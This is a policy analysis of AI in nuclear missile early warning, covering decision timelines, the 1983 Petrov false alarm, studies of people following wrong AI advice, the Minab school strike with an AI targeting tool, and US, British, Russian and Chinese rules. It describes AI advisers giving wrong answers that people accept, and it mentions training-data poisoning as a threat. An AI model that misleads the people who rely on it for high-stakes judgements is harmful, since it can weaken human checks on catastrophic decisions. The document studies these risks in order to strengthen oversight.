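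The longest delay in the warning part of the timetable is the three to seven minutes between the satellite assessment and radar confirmation. Most of this delay occurs because the radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, which no software can change. Commanders hold their first conferences while they wait, so AI that shortened those conferences would not make the confirmation arrive sooner.

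AI could save time at both ends of that gap. It might calculate the missile's direction from fewer satellite images, although it would still need images that show the missile moving. After the radar detection, it could speed up the half-minute assessment and perhaps the final conference with the President, for which Marsh allows about a minute. Together these might save one or two minutes. For an ICBM, that adds little to a President's 14 to 21 minutes. For a submarine-launched missile, it could double the time available, but only if the radar detects the missile early enough. In the slowest case, the radar confirms the attack at 9.5 minutes, after the last moment to order a launch, so faster software after that point cannot help.

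Commanders could save more time by not waiting for radar. In the figures that Barrett and colleagues used, acting on one type of sensor instead of two raises the most likely American decision time from about 15 minutes to 20 for an ICBM attack, and from almost nothing to just over three minutes for a submarine attack. AI could make this tempting by attaching a very high confidence score to the satellite data. But in the worked example, giving up the second type of sensor reduces the chance that an alert is real from 49 to 0.1 per cent. To make up for that, the model producing the score would need an almost impossibly low false alarm rate.

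AI may do more good by helping crews to dismiss false alarms sooner. In the 2013 model, the probability that a false alarm is still unresolved when time runs out is e^(−*w*/*y*), where *w* is the decision time and *y* is the average time needed to resolve an alarm. If *y* is 3.5 minutes, its most likely value, 24 per cent of false alarms would remain unresolved after five minutes. An extra minute of decision time would reduce this to 18 per cent, but cutting *y* by a minute would reduce it to 14 per cent. The researchers note that they had little data to support this formula, and the alarms that are hardest for people to resolve may also be the hardest for software. Still, the result is a good reason to fund tools that find the cause of a false alarm, such as a program that immediately compares a track with known satellites and the position of the Sun.

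### Will leaders really have more time?

Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, argues that AI in early warning could reduce risk by giving leaders more time to decide and de-escalate. She adds that false positives could increase the risk, particularly when nobody can explain why a neural network raised the alarm. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, report that scholars are similarly divided. Some expect machines to act so fast that a crisis escalates before people can intervene, while others expect more accurate and timely warning to give leaders time to think carefully. Lin also writes that AI might either resolve conflicting signals faster or produce more false signs of attack.

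The optimistic argument depends on the leader getting the minutes that AI saves. Militaries may instead add steps to the response, make plans that depend on the earlier warning, or wait for more data before they brief the President. The early-warning satellites of the 1970s are a partial precedent. They detected ICBMs many minutes before the northern radars could, which gave commanders longer to check a warning. But the extra time also made it more practical to launch American missiles before Soviet ones landed, and that option entered the war plan soon afterwards.

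Rivals can also shorten the time available for a decision. In 1983 Anatoly Alexandrov, president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, complained that new American missiles in Europe would cut the time for preventing a nuclear war from about 30 minutes to between five and seven. He threatened a policy of automatic retaliation in response. Marsh, who quotes him, points out that submarine missiles had already cut it to about that. Deploying one new weapon could remove far more time than AI is likely to save. And if AI helps a country launch faster, its opponent may feel less safe and speed up its own procedures.

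The gain may not always disappear. One or two minutes could matter a great deal in a submarine attack, and a government could decide in advance to reserve any time it saves for checking the warning. Without such a decision, faster detection can just as easily lead to a faster launch. There is little direct evidence about what militaries would do, so we can say only that AI may give leaders more time, depending on policy.

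### Giving up launch on warning

A government can gain much more time by changing its plans for its own weapons. A President who will not fire until nuclear warheads have exploded on American territory does not have to decide before impact. Waiting also tests the warning. As Marsh observes, if the system predicts an impact in ten minutes and nothing has happened after fifteen, there was probably no launch.

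The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) argues that keeping hundreds of American and Russian weapons ready for rapid launch raises the risk of a mistaken attack without appreciably improving security. The Nuclear Threat Initiative has also called for both countries to end this practice. Lin notes that a country without silo-based missiles would have no need to launch them on warning, though he takes no position on whether the United States should give them up.

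The main objection to waiting is that an enemy that knew the President would wait could try to destroy the American missile silos in one attack, and might also kill the President and cut communications. Supporters of the silos add that destroying them would take hundreds of warheads, so a small surprise attack would be pointless.

For the United States, the objection is serious but not decisive. Submarines at sea would survive, and an enemy would have to use just as many warheads on the silos whether or not the President planned to launch early. The threat to communications is harder to dismiss, since submarine crews need orders. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies notes summarise an older analysis that concluded enough of the American command system would survive to make massive retaliation certain, even if delayed. The objection is stronger for Russia and China, which rely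 more heavily on land-based missiles.

A government could also keep its missiles but make them slower to fire, for example by removing a part that takes hours to replace. This prevents a hasty launch, but in a crisis both sides might race to put the parts back, and each would struggle to verify that the other had removed them. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, suggested that countries take weapons off alert secretly and only some of the time, so that an attacker could never be sure when they were vulnerable. In Barrett and colleagues' model, the median risk falls from 0.9 to 0.5 per cent a year if both countries do this half the time. This follows almost directly from their assumption that a false alarm cannot cause a launch while the weapons are off alert.

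Moving missile submarines away from the other country's coast has a larger effect in the same model. The median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year if both countries did so, and to 0.5 per cent if only one did. A submarine missile would then take about as long to arrive as an ICBM, which in Marsh's timetable means 18 more minutes. The benefit depends on the other side believing that the submarines have moved, but submarines are designed to be hard to find. A country could also use the agreement as cover to bring a submarine close for a surprise attack.

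Even if the United States gave up launch on warning, Russia could still launch by mistake. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, as summarised by Baum (2020), advises the United States to consider visible changes to its forces that would make them less threatening to Russia's ability to retaliate. If Russian leaders were confident that enough of their weapons would survive an attack, they would have less reason to act on a warning they had not had time to check.

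## What a human check can and cannot catch

Extra minutes help only if the people checking a warning can find out that it is wrong. Arms control writers often cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 rejected a computer's warning of an American attack. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) describes the usual lesson, that only human judgement stood between a computer error and a nuclear war, but the record of that night supports a narrower conclusion.

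### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Oko early-warning satellites. In the early hours of 26 September a siren sounded and a red screen displayed "launch". The system then reported four more launches, changed its message to "missile strike", and rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". Petrov described these events in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*. He telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. When nothing had exploded twenty-three minutes later, he knew he had been right. Shuster (2017), in *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War*, reports that investigators took six months to establish that the satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missiles.

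Petrov had several reasons for doubt but no proof. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes that he expected a real attack to begin with a barrage, not five missiles, and that he distrusted the satellite system. He knew the command centre well because he had helped design and install it. The alert also seemed suspiciously clear, since it had passed all of the system's 28 or 29 checks. A separate group of operators told him they had seen no missiles. Ground radar showed nothing either, but it could not yet have detected missiles from the United States.

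The operators' report was probably the best of this evidence because they had not relied on the computer's interpretation, though they could not rule out a faulty sensor if they were watching pictures from the same satellites. The argument about the number of missiles was weaker. The same reasoning would have made NORAD's false alarm of November 1979 look real, and Russian planners thought in 1995 that even a single rocket might begin an attack.

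Petrov later put the odds that the alert was real at 50-50, but he told his commanders it was false, a more confident report than he could justify. He explained to Shuster that he did not want to be responsible for starting a third world war. That was a good reason to hold back, but it was a judgement about consequences and did not establish that the warning was wrong.

Petrov probably did not prevent a war single-handedly. An alert had already gone automatically to the general staff, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), from a Russian research institute, quotes a retired general who says the satellite system was still in trial operation. Another command centre would have compared the alert with other sensors before anyone told the Soviet leaders. The Soviet military had also organised its forces mainly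 to retaliate after absorbing an attack, so the leaders would probably have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The PIR Center article is hostile to Petrov's fame and relies heavily on that one general, but it also finds real inconsistencies in his interviews. In some he said the operators' information helped him decide, and in others that the rules forbade him to use it.

Petrov thought that his colleagues would have raised the alarm. He told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that the others had learned to give and obey orders. Nobody can verify this, but a human check is a weak safeguard if it depends on who is on shift.

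### How often people follow wrong advice

No published experiment appears to have tested how missile-warning crews respond to AI. Schwartz and Horowitz's survey experiments on automated nuclear weapons measured whether British MPs and members of the public found nuclear threats credible. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) used a closer setting, a simulated control room where 92 participants handled alarms. It divided them into four equal groups with different levels of support, including one group with an AI system to advise them. Researchers could adapt this design to missile warning by using recorded false alarms.

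The best evidence from a military task comes from a study of aircraft identification. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, that they believed came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

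People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for those with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. The drop to 16 per cent is less certain than it looks, because only 25 people answered both questions about AI correctly. Switching was not always a mistake, since half of the advice was meant to be right.

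*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the test with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The researchers analysed the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Across all these rounds, including those in which the AI was right, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the comparison group 9.0 per cent. For rounds in which the advice was wrong, the researchers estimated the rates at 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task.

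They also report that the cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that people distrusted the AI far more often than they trusted it too much. This probably overstates the distrust. The paper describes selecting rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. However, 236 cadets played five easy rounds each, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, which gives about 524 easy rounds with advice, including those where the AI agreed with the cadet. The analysis includes 516 rounds, so it seems to count many cadets who already agreed with the AI and had no reason to switch.

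Studies of chatbots have found much higher rates of error. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning questions in three experiments and let most of them consult a chatbot secretly set to give some wrong answers. In the first experiment, with 359 participants, those who opened the chat followed wrong advice 79.8 per cent of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender* reports that participants got 46 per cent of answers right without the chatbot, 71 per cent when it was accurate and 31 per cent when it was faulty. Using the chatbot also made them more confident, even when it misled them.

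Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied how often an AI persuades people over several conversations. Participants answered difficult questions, discussed five of them with an AI and then answered again. An AI that was always wrong persuaded participants 48 per cent of the time if they never learned the correct answers, and 21 per cent of the time if they learned them after each conversation.

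| Study | Participants and task | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | Cadets identifying aircraft they could see | About 8% |
| Kahn and colleagues | Members of the public, same task | About 18% |
| Jones and colleagues | Difficult questions, AI always wrong, answers revealed | 21% |
| Jones and colleagues | Difficult questions, AI always wrong, answers not revealed | 48% |
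| Shaw and Nave | Reasoning questions, after choosing to open the chat | About 80% |

The tasks differ too much to compare directly, but the pattern is plausible. The cadets could look at the aircraft again and compare it with a guide. In a pilot test of the questions that Jones and colleagues used, people answered only 47 per cent correctly, slightly worse than guessing, so the study's participants had little knowledge of their own with which to test a fluent argument. A general who reads an AI summary of a missile attack may be in a position more like that of these participants than that of the cadets.

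None of these studies covers the error that matters most for software that removes false tracks, which is people failing to act because the machine gave no alert. Kahn and colleagues point out that their design could not measure this.

### Patriot in 2003 and Minab in 2026

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate accidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute both accidents partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and in the equipment that tells friendly aircraft from enemy ones, and partly to an established practice of relying on the automated settings. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile heading for the battery. Britain's Ministry of Defence found in 2004 that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide and that their training had not focused on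 identifying false alarms. Missing communications equipment had also left them without a wider picture of the airspace, so although they controlled the battery, they had little to go on except the system's classification.

The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 raises a similar problem on a larger scale. It killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to Agahi. The American military had classified the building as part of a naval facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, says that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry.

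The role of AI in the strike is disputed. The military was using Palantir's Maven system, which included Anthropic's Claude model and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. At one target every 86 seconds, careful checking would have required many people working in parallel or a lot of work in advance. But the wrong entry was older than the AI system, and people could have made the same mistake without it. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026). The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026). It is unclear whether anyone carried out an optional check of the underlying intelligence.

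Whatever the findings, another reviewer using the same database would have found the same wrong entry. A newer photograph or the analyst's note could have exposed the mistake. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare targets with public maps, so AI could also have helped prevent the strike if engineers had given it better data.

### Separate evidence and a first judgement

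A person verifying a missile warning therefore needs evidence that has not passed through the software that produced the warning. This condition has the strongest support, because separate evidence exposed the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 and the mistaken report about the Chinese ship.

The satellite channel in the previous section's worked example produces 99 real alerts and 100,000 false ones over 100,000 years. Suppose a reviewer sees only the AI's output, accepts every real alert and wrongly accepts 8 per cent of the false ones, roughly the cadets' error rate. About 8,000 false alerts would get through, and an accepted alert would have a 1.2 per cent chance of being real. If an independent radar that repeats one false alarm in 1,000 checked the alerts instead, that chance would be 49 per cent. The cadets' error rate may not apply to warning crews, but a reviewer's rate would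 have to be about 80 times lower than the cadets' to match the radar.

People can do much better than this when they have other sensors to consult. NORAD's staff, for example, forwarded only six of the 999 possible threats in the Cold War figures. At that rate, they would accept about 600 of the 100,000 false alerts, and the chance that an accepted alert was real would be about 14 per cent.

Operators could also record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Participants in the aircraft studies did this, and most kept their answer when the AI was wrong. Participants in the study by Jones and colleagues also answered first, but many still changed their minds. A first judgement probably helps most when people can base it on something they can see. The case for recording one is reasonable but indirect, because none of these experiments compared the same task with and without a first judgement.

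Militaries could test a human check with little extra work by having operators review the sensor data for each event and mark it as likely, unlikely or unclear before they see the AI's score. Space Force crews track about nine potential missile events an hour on average. During a large attack there would be too many events, so crews might limit this step to those that could threaten their own country. The check would also leave a record of how often the AI changed operators' minds and whether they were right to change them.

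### Doubt, time and permission to say no

Warning displays should show uncertainty, although people do not always respond to it. In the aircraft experiment, the cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told that their adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told that testing was still under way. The comparable members of the public changed their answers at nearly the same rate in both cases. The labels described the adviser in general, so the result does not show how people would react to a confidence score for a single missile track.

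A confidence score may also be wrong, as it was in 1983. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) argues that the siren and flashing red screen could have increased automation bias. A display that read "five launches, one satellite system, no radar confirmation yet" would have given Petrov's superiors much more information than the confidence rating "highest". Operators also need an easy way to report that they do not know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that AI advice makes people less likely to withhold judgement, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate.

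More time helps only if people use it to look for new evidence. Shaw and Nave put some participants under time pressure, and faulty AI lowered accuracy with or without it. A few extra minutes may therefore achieve little if operators spend them on the same summary instead of checking a satellite warning against radar. Nazir and Imtiaz favour "default-to-delay" software, which slows the process down when it receives unusual data. This could prevent some mistakes, but it would not have worked in 1983 if the delay had depended on the computer registering uncertainty. A rule that delayed any warning from a single type of sensor would have worked, but it would also delay a real one.

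Operators must be able to reject a warning without fear of punishment. The evidence is mostly historical. Petrov received a reprimand a few days after the false alarm, officially for mistakes in his logbook. KGB officers abroad were also under pressure to report signs of an attack that many of them did not expect. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. If the normal procedure is to pass on whatever the AI reports, an operator may be blamed more for stopping a real warning than for forwarding a false alarm, because stopping a warning is a personal decision. Commanders can reduce the pressure to forward warnings by reviewing both kinds of mistake in the same way and by protecting any officer who gave honest reasons at the time.

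### Drills with false alarms

Real attacks are so rare that crews cannot learn from experience how far to trust an AI warning. Drills can supply some of that experience, because instructors know the right answer and can reveal it immediately. The fall from 48 to 21 per cent in the study by Jones and colleagues is good evidence that such feedback helps people recognise a bad adviser.

Warning crews would mostly face rare mistakes by an AI that is usually right, and these are harder to learn to catch. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave participants feedback and paid them for correct answers, but faulty AI still lowered accuracy. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found more automation bias with systems that are consistently very accurate than with systems whose accuracy varies. If an AI made one serious mistake a year, an operator on a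 three-year posting would have about three chances to notice one. Monthly drills, each with one planted error, would add 36 chances over the same posting.

If nearly every dramatic warning in training turns out to be false, drills may also teach crews to assume that a real one is false. Instructors should mix false alarms with realistic attacks, and include cases where the AI wrongly dismisses a missile. They should also run drills on equipment that cannot send data to live displays, to avoid a repeat of November 1979, when simulated attack data appeared on them.

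In March 2026, Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* found little evidence that the Pentagon was trying to preserve the skills of people using its newer AI tools, or even monitoring how the tools affected them. A former senior official suggested that the rush to deploy the models might be the reason. The article covers language models in general, though, and missile-warning crews may be better prepared than most users because they already train regularly.

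### When people reject a true warning

People who have the authority to overrule a machine can also do so when it is right. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this identification and treated the aircraft as a threat.

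On the morning of 7 December 1941, two American soldiers at a radar station in Hawaii detected a large group of aircraft approaching from the north. They telephoned Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, who assumed the aircraft were American bombers he was expecting from California and told the soldiers not to worry. The aircraft were Japanese, on their way to attack Pearl Harbor. Tyler's assumption was reasonable, but he did not check it, and the soldiers had not told him how many aircraft there were.

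These cases are a serious argument for good automated warning and against any rule that lets one person cancel an alert without telling anyone. They do not justify removing the human check, because nobody can undo a mistaken launch, whereas an officer who wrongly doubts a real attack can still learn from other sensors that it is real. That may happen too late if a nearby submarine fired the missile.

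Much of the danger comes from forcing the reviewer to choose between "real" and "false". An operator should be able to mark a warning as unconfirmed, give the reason and keep the track visible to the next command centre while other sensors look for the missile. With that option, Petrov could have reported five launches that only the satellite system had detected, and told his commanders that he thought the odds of a real attack were even.

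## What national law and policy require today

Published U.S. law on AI in missile warning requires almost none of the safeguards that past false alarms suggest, such as giving the reviewer separate evidence or limiting what software may discard. Congress has legislated on AI and nuclear weapons, but mainly on how the military carries out a launch order. Most other nuclear-armed states have published no more than a sentence or two of policy.

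### The defence acts for 2025 and 2026

Each year Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy and authorises spending. Section 1638 of the act for 2025 was the first American law on AI in nuclear weapons systems, according to *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision.

The section, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, has two parts. The first is a "sense of Congress", an opinion that creates no legal duty. In it, Congress sees opportunities for AI to strengthen "the security of critical strategic communications and early warning networks", and urges care that AI does not make strategic assets easier to compromise. Encode interprets the section as allowing AI in early warning, and the section does not forbid it. But Congress wrote about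 the security of the networks, which could just mean protecting them from hackers, and did not mention software that detects missiles or assesses attacks.

The second part is a statement of policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Congress named three ways this might happen: AI could affect how weapons function, affect "the validation of communications from command authorities", or remove "positive human actions" from carrying out a President's decision. Validation means checking that an order comes from someone entitled to give it, so it protects messages sent down from the President rather than missile warnings sent up. The human actions also come after the President has decided.

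If a learned model mistook sunlight for missiles and the President ordered a launch in response, crews who authenticated the order and turned their keys would still comply with the provisions on validation and human action. The three items in section 1638 look more like a complete list than a set of examples, although a lawyer could argue that checking a warning is itself a nuclear safeguard. Even where the section clearly applies, it is weak because Congress wrote "should" and attached no test, deadline or penalty.

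The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, has nearly two dozen provisions on AI. Many aim to speed up AI adoption (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026), but others order the Pentagon to write standards. *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the two most relevant here. Section 1512 requires a security policy for all AI used in the Defense Department, covering threats such as poisoned training data, counterfeit parts and unauthorised access. Section 1533 sets up a team to develop a department-wide framework for assessing AI, with performance standards and testing procedures.

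Sections 1512 and 1533 both bind the Pentagon and are broad enough to include missile-warning software. However, section 1512 is about tampering, and a model can miss a launch without having been tampered with. The framework under section 1533 could address ordinary errors, but a standard for the whole department is unlikely to specify how many real launches a false-track filter may discard. Section 6603, which calls for testing standards for common uses of AI in the intelligence agencies, is the closest the act comes to regulating pre-launch detection.

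The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* reviews the act's main nuclear provisions, none of which concerns AI in warning. Section 1632 affects warning indirectly by making permanent a requirement, included in every annual act since 2017, that the Air Force deploy at least 400 ICBMs. Those missiles create the tightest deadline for checking a warning, so the section makes the main source of time pressure harder to remove.

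### The 2026 memorandum and Directive 3000.09

President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June 2026. It orders the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster while making it reliable, steerable, controllable and accountable, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026). A presidential memorandum binds the executive branch, but a president can replace it without Congress's approval. The reliability requirement could apply to missile warning, but it would have little effect without a measurable standard.

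The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The revised directive does not appear to be public, so the January 2023 version is still the best guide to the policy. That version binds the whole department and requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) points out that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

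The 2023 directive covers weapon systems and excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not apply to an infrared satellite or the software that counts missiles in its images. Some warning sensors also guide missile-defence interceptors, and the directive could apply to them in that role. It would then govern the decision to fire an interceptor, but probably not the report that goes to the President. The Pentagon could widen the directive's scope in the revision, since the memorandum calls for AI that respects operational authorities and the chain of command.

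Gaps in the law matter more now because AI companies have less power to set their own limits. On 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang reports that in February and March the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Neither safeguard concerned missile warning, but a company that wanted to keep its language model out of attack assessments would have difficulty citing a law that supported its position.

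### The bills for 2027

On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence act for 2027. The draft would prohibit AI from making any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". If enacted, this would be a binding ban, unlike section 1638. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft also requires "ultimate human responsibility" over lethal force more generally.

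The launch ban would not restrict the use of AI in early warning. The President could receive an AI-generated warning, with 99 per cent confidence, that 200 missiles were on their way. A launch ordered in response would comply with the ban because a person had made the decision, even if the President felt there was no other choice.

Other parts of the draft could be more useful for early warning. The committee wants systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that the systems work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". A new repository would collect data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Liang notes that the administration's budget request would cut the testing office's funding by two-thirds, which makes thorough testing less likely.

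A false missile alarm caused by AI is the kind of near miss that investigators would want in such a repository. Whether it would be included depends on how the Pentagon interprets the law, because the committee built its framework around autonomous weapons and the use of force, and warning software does not select targets. A separate section orders a study of how AI affects "essential warfighter skills". The Pentagon could choose to include warning crews' ability to interpret sensor data without a model's help.

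U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a stricter approach on 2 June in the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. Her office's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026) describes the bill as a ban on using AI to target or launch nuclear weapons. The committee's draft has no ban on targeting. Such a ban could affect pre-launch detection, since software that tracks mobile launchers for warning can also supply targets. The military would presumably have to keep the software's results out of its nuclear target lists but could still use them to look for signs of attack.

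Gillibrand's bill also goes further on oversight, though its coverage of warning is ambiguous. It defines "high-consequence" applications to include "any use relating to nuclear command, control, and communications", which includes early warning. But the list of categories that the Defence Secretary must designate mentions only AI that selects targets for a nuclear weapon or carries out its launch or detonation. The Secretary could add any category that might cause "strategic surprise" or major mission failure if it malfunctioned. Missile warning would easily qualify, but a Secretary who wanted to leave it out could argue that adding it was discretionary.

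If the bill covered warning software, an official at least as senior as an Under Secretary of Defense or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to approve it in writing. Before that, the Pentagon would have to test it under realistic conditions, document its known failure modes, prepare a fallback and keep logs. It would also have to tell Congress 15 days before it first used a new category of application, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances.

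The bill would also require a procedure for passing doubts upwards and an accountable person with the "authority and practical ability" to override the software. These are sensible conditions for a warning officer, but the officer would be entitled only to information that explains the software's output, and only "to the extent technically feasible", not to evidence obtained independently of the software. Even with a full explanation of how the Soviet computer had reached its conclusion, Petrov would not have known whether radar would confirm it.

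The bill would also require AI companies that supply "frontier" models to report tampering with training data within 72 hours and worrying model behaviour within seven days. Frontier models are general-purpose or other large models that the Secretary designates as significant for national security. This definition would probably cover a language model that briefs commanders but not a small classifier of missile tracks, even though a mistake by the classifier could be just as serious.

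Two other proposals focus on the use of nuclear weapons. Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, introduced in the Senate in March, would prohibit using AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". The HALO Act would write into law an existing Pentagon policy against removing people from decisions on nuclear use, according to the government technology outlet MeriTalk. It would also protect personnel who report safety problems with AI, including through anonymous channels. That could help a warning officer who had lost confidence in a model.

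None of these proposals had become law by 8 December 2026. The U.S. Senate referred Gillibrand's bill to the Armed Services Committee. The committee's own draft of the defence act also stalled for a time when, on 23 July, senators withdrew a motion to take it up (BillTrack50, 2026). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version but the Senate's had cleared only the committee. The version the House committee approved in June was much less specific about AI. It required the Pentagon to update its own directive and left most of the details to the department.

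On 8 December Representative Mike Rogers put forward the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It appears to be the text that the two chambers negotiated, since it refers to a joint explanatory statement. Its titles on procurement and research list neither a nuclear launch ban nor an AI incident repository, but Congress usually places nuclear and AI provisions in later titles. Whether the Senate's ban survived is unconfirmed, so it is safest to treat it as a proposal.

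### Does "informing" a decision include warning?

The policies that come closest to covering early warning are political promises rather than statutes, so no court or inspector can enforce them. In July 2022 Britain, France and the United States submitted a joint paper to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising to maintain human control of, and involvement in, "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment".

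On an ordinary reading, "informing" includes missile warning. A report of incoming missiles is the most important information a leader could receive before deciding whether to launch, and "informing" would add very little to "executing" if it excluded such reports. It is less clear which steps in the warning chain are "critical". Computers have processed sensor data without a person's approval since the 1950s, so the three governments are very unlikely to have meant that a person must check every piece of data.

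A reasonable interpretation is that a person must make the assessment whenever a warning moves to a higher level of command. NORAD's commander would clearly have to judge whether an attack was under way. But if a filter discarded tracks before any operator saw them, the three governments could regard that as ordinary data processing and still believe they were keeping their promise.

"Involvement" is also a low standard. An officer who reads an AI summary and forwards it is involved, even without seeing any sensor data. The evidence on automation bias suggests that such an officer would be a poor check on the AI.

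The United States has repeatedly promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing a President's decisions on nuclear use. The Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 included this promise, and STRATCOM made a similar one in 2025. A binding White House framework of October 2024 went further and forbade agencies to use AI to remove a person from those actions. It is the strongest public American rule on the human role in warning, though Trump's June 2026 memorandum may have replaced it.

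Britain's Defence AI Strategy of June 2022 also makes a narrower promise, to maintain "human political control" of the country's nuclear weapons however it uses AI in its strategic systems. This protects the Prime Minister's authority over the weapons but does little to cover the information the Prime Minister receives. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee urged ministers to work for an international ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The government's reply in February 2024 repeated the commitment to political control but did not adopt a ban. JSP 936, the general rules for military AI across the Ministry of Defence, was published in November 2024. It requires senior officials to take responsibility for AI projects. That requirement should cover warning software too, but JSP 936 sets no special standard for it.

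France's public position rests mainly on the joint paper. The French and British promises are easier to keep than the American one because both countries rely mainly on submarines that an enemy would struggle to find, so neither has to launch within minutes of a warning. They have time to make a person check the evidence, and to wait for better evidence if the first report is doubtful.

### China and Russia

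In a joint statement with the United States in November 2024, China accepted human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. It has published no similar commitment on early warning. In a December 2021 position paper, China asked governments to keep weapon systems under human control, but the paper dealt with military AI in general.

Since 1964 China has also promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. This does not protect against a false alarm, because leaders who believed a false report of incoming missiles would think they were retaliating. Keeping the promise therefore depends heavily on reliable warning, especially as China moves towards launching on warning. Outsiders cannot tell from published policy what human verification the Chinese military requires before it reports an attack.

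Russia has made no public promise comparable to that of the three Western powers. Its nuclear doctrine leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the President. One condition that could justify nuclear use is reliable information that ballistic missiles have been launched against Russia or its allies. The version that President Vladimir Putin approved on 19 November 2024 added another, reliable information about a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or similar weapons that cross the Russian border.

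Russia's requirement of reliable information is unusual because it makes the quality of a warning part of the published conditions for nuclear use. The doctrine has the authority of a presidential decree, but it does not define "reliable" or mention AI. A Russian commander could meet the condition with confirmation from satellites and radar, or with a high confidence score from software that had combined their data. The score would be much weaker evidence if one model had processed both kinds of data.

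### Where the public rules run out

The table shows the public rules that apply to each link of the warning chain and the most important questions they leave open.

| Link | Public rules that apply | Questions left open |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence before a launch | Testing standards for AI in US intelligence agencies | Whether an AI forecast of attack may raise the alert level of nuclear forces |
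| Satellite data and ground processing | US rules on AI security and assessment | How many real launches software may miss or discard |
| Radar tracking | Same US rules | Whether radars and satellites may use the same model |
| Warning centre | Same US rules; perhaps the Western promise on "informing" | Whether one program may merge all the evidence before a person sees it |
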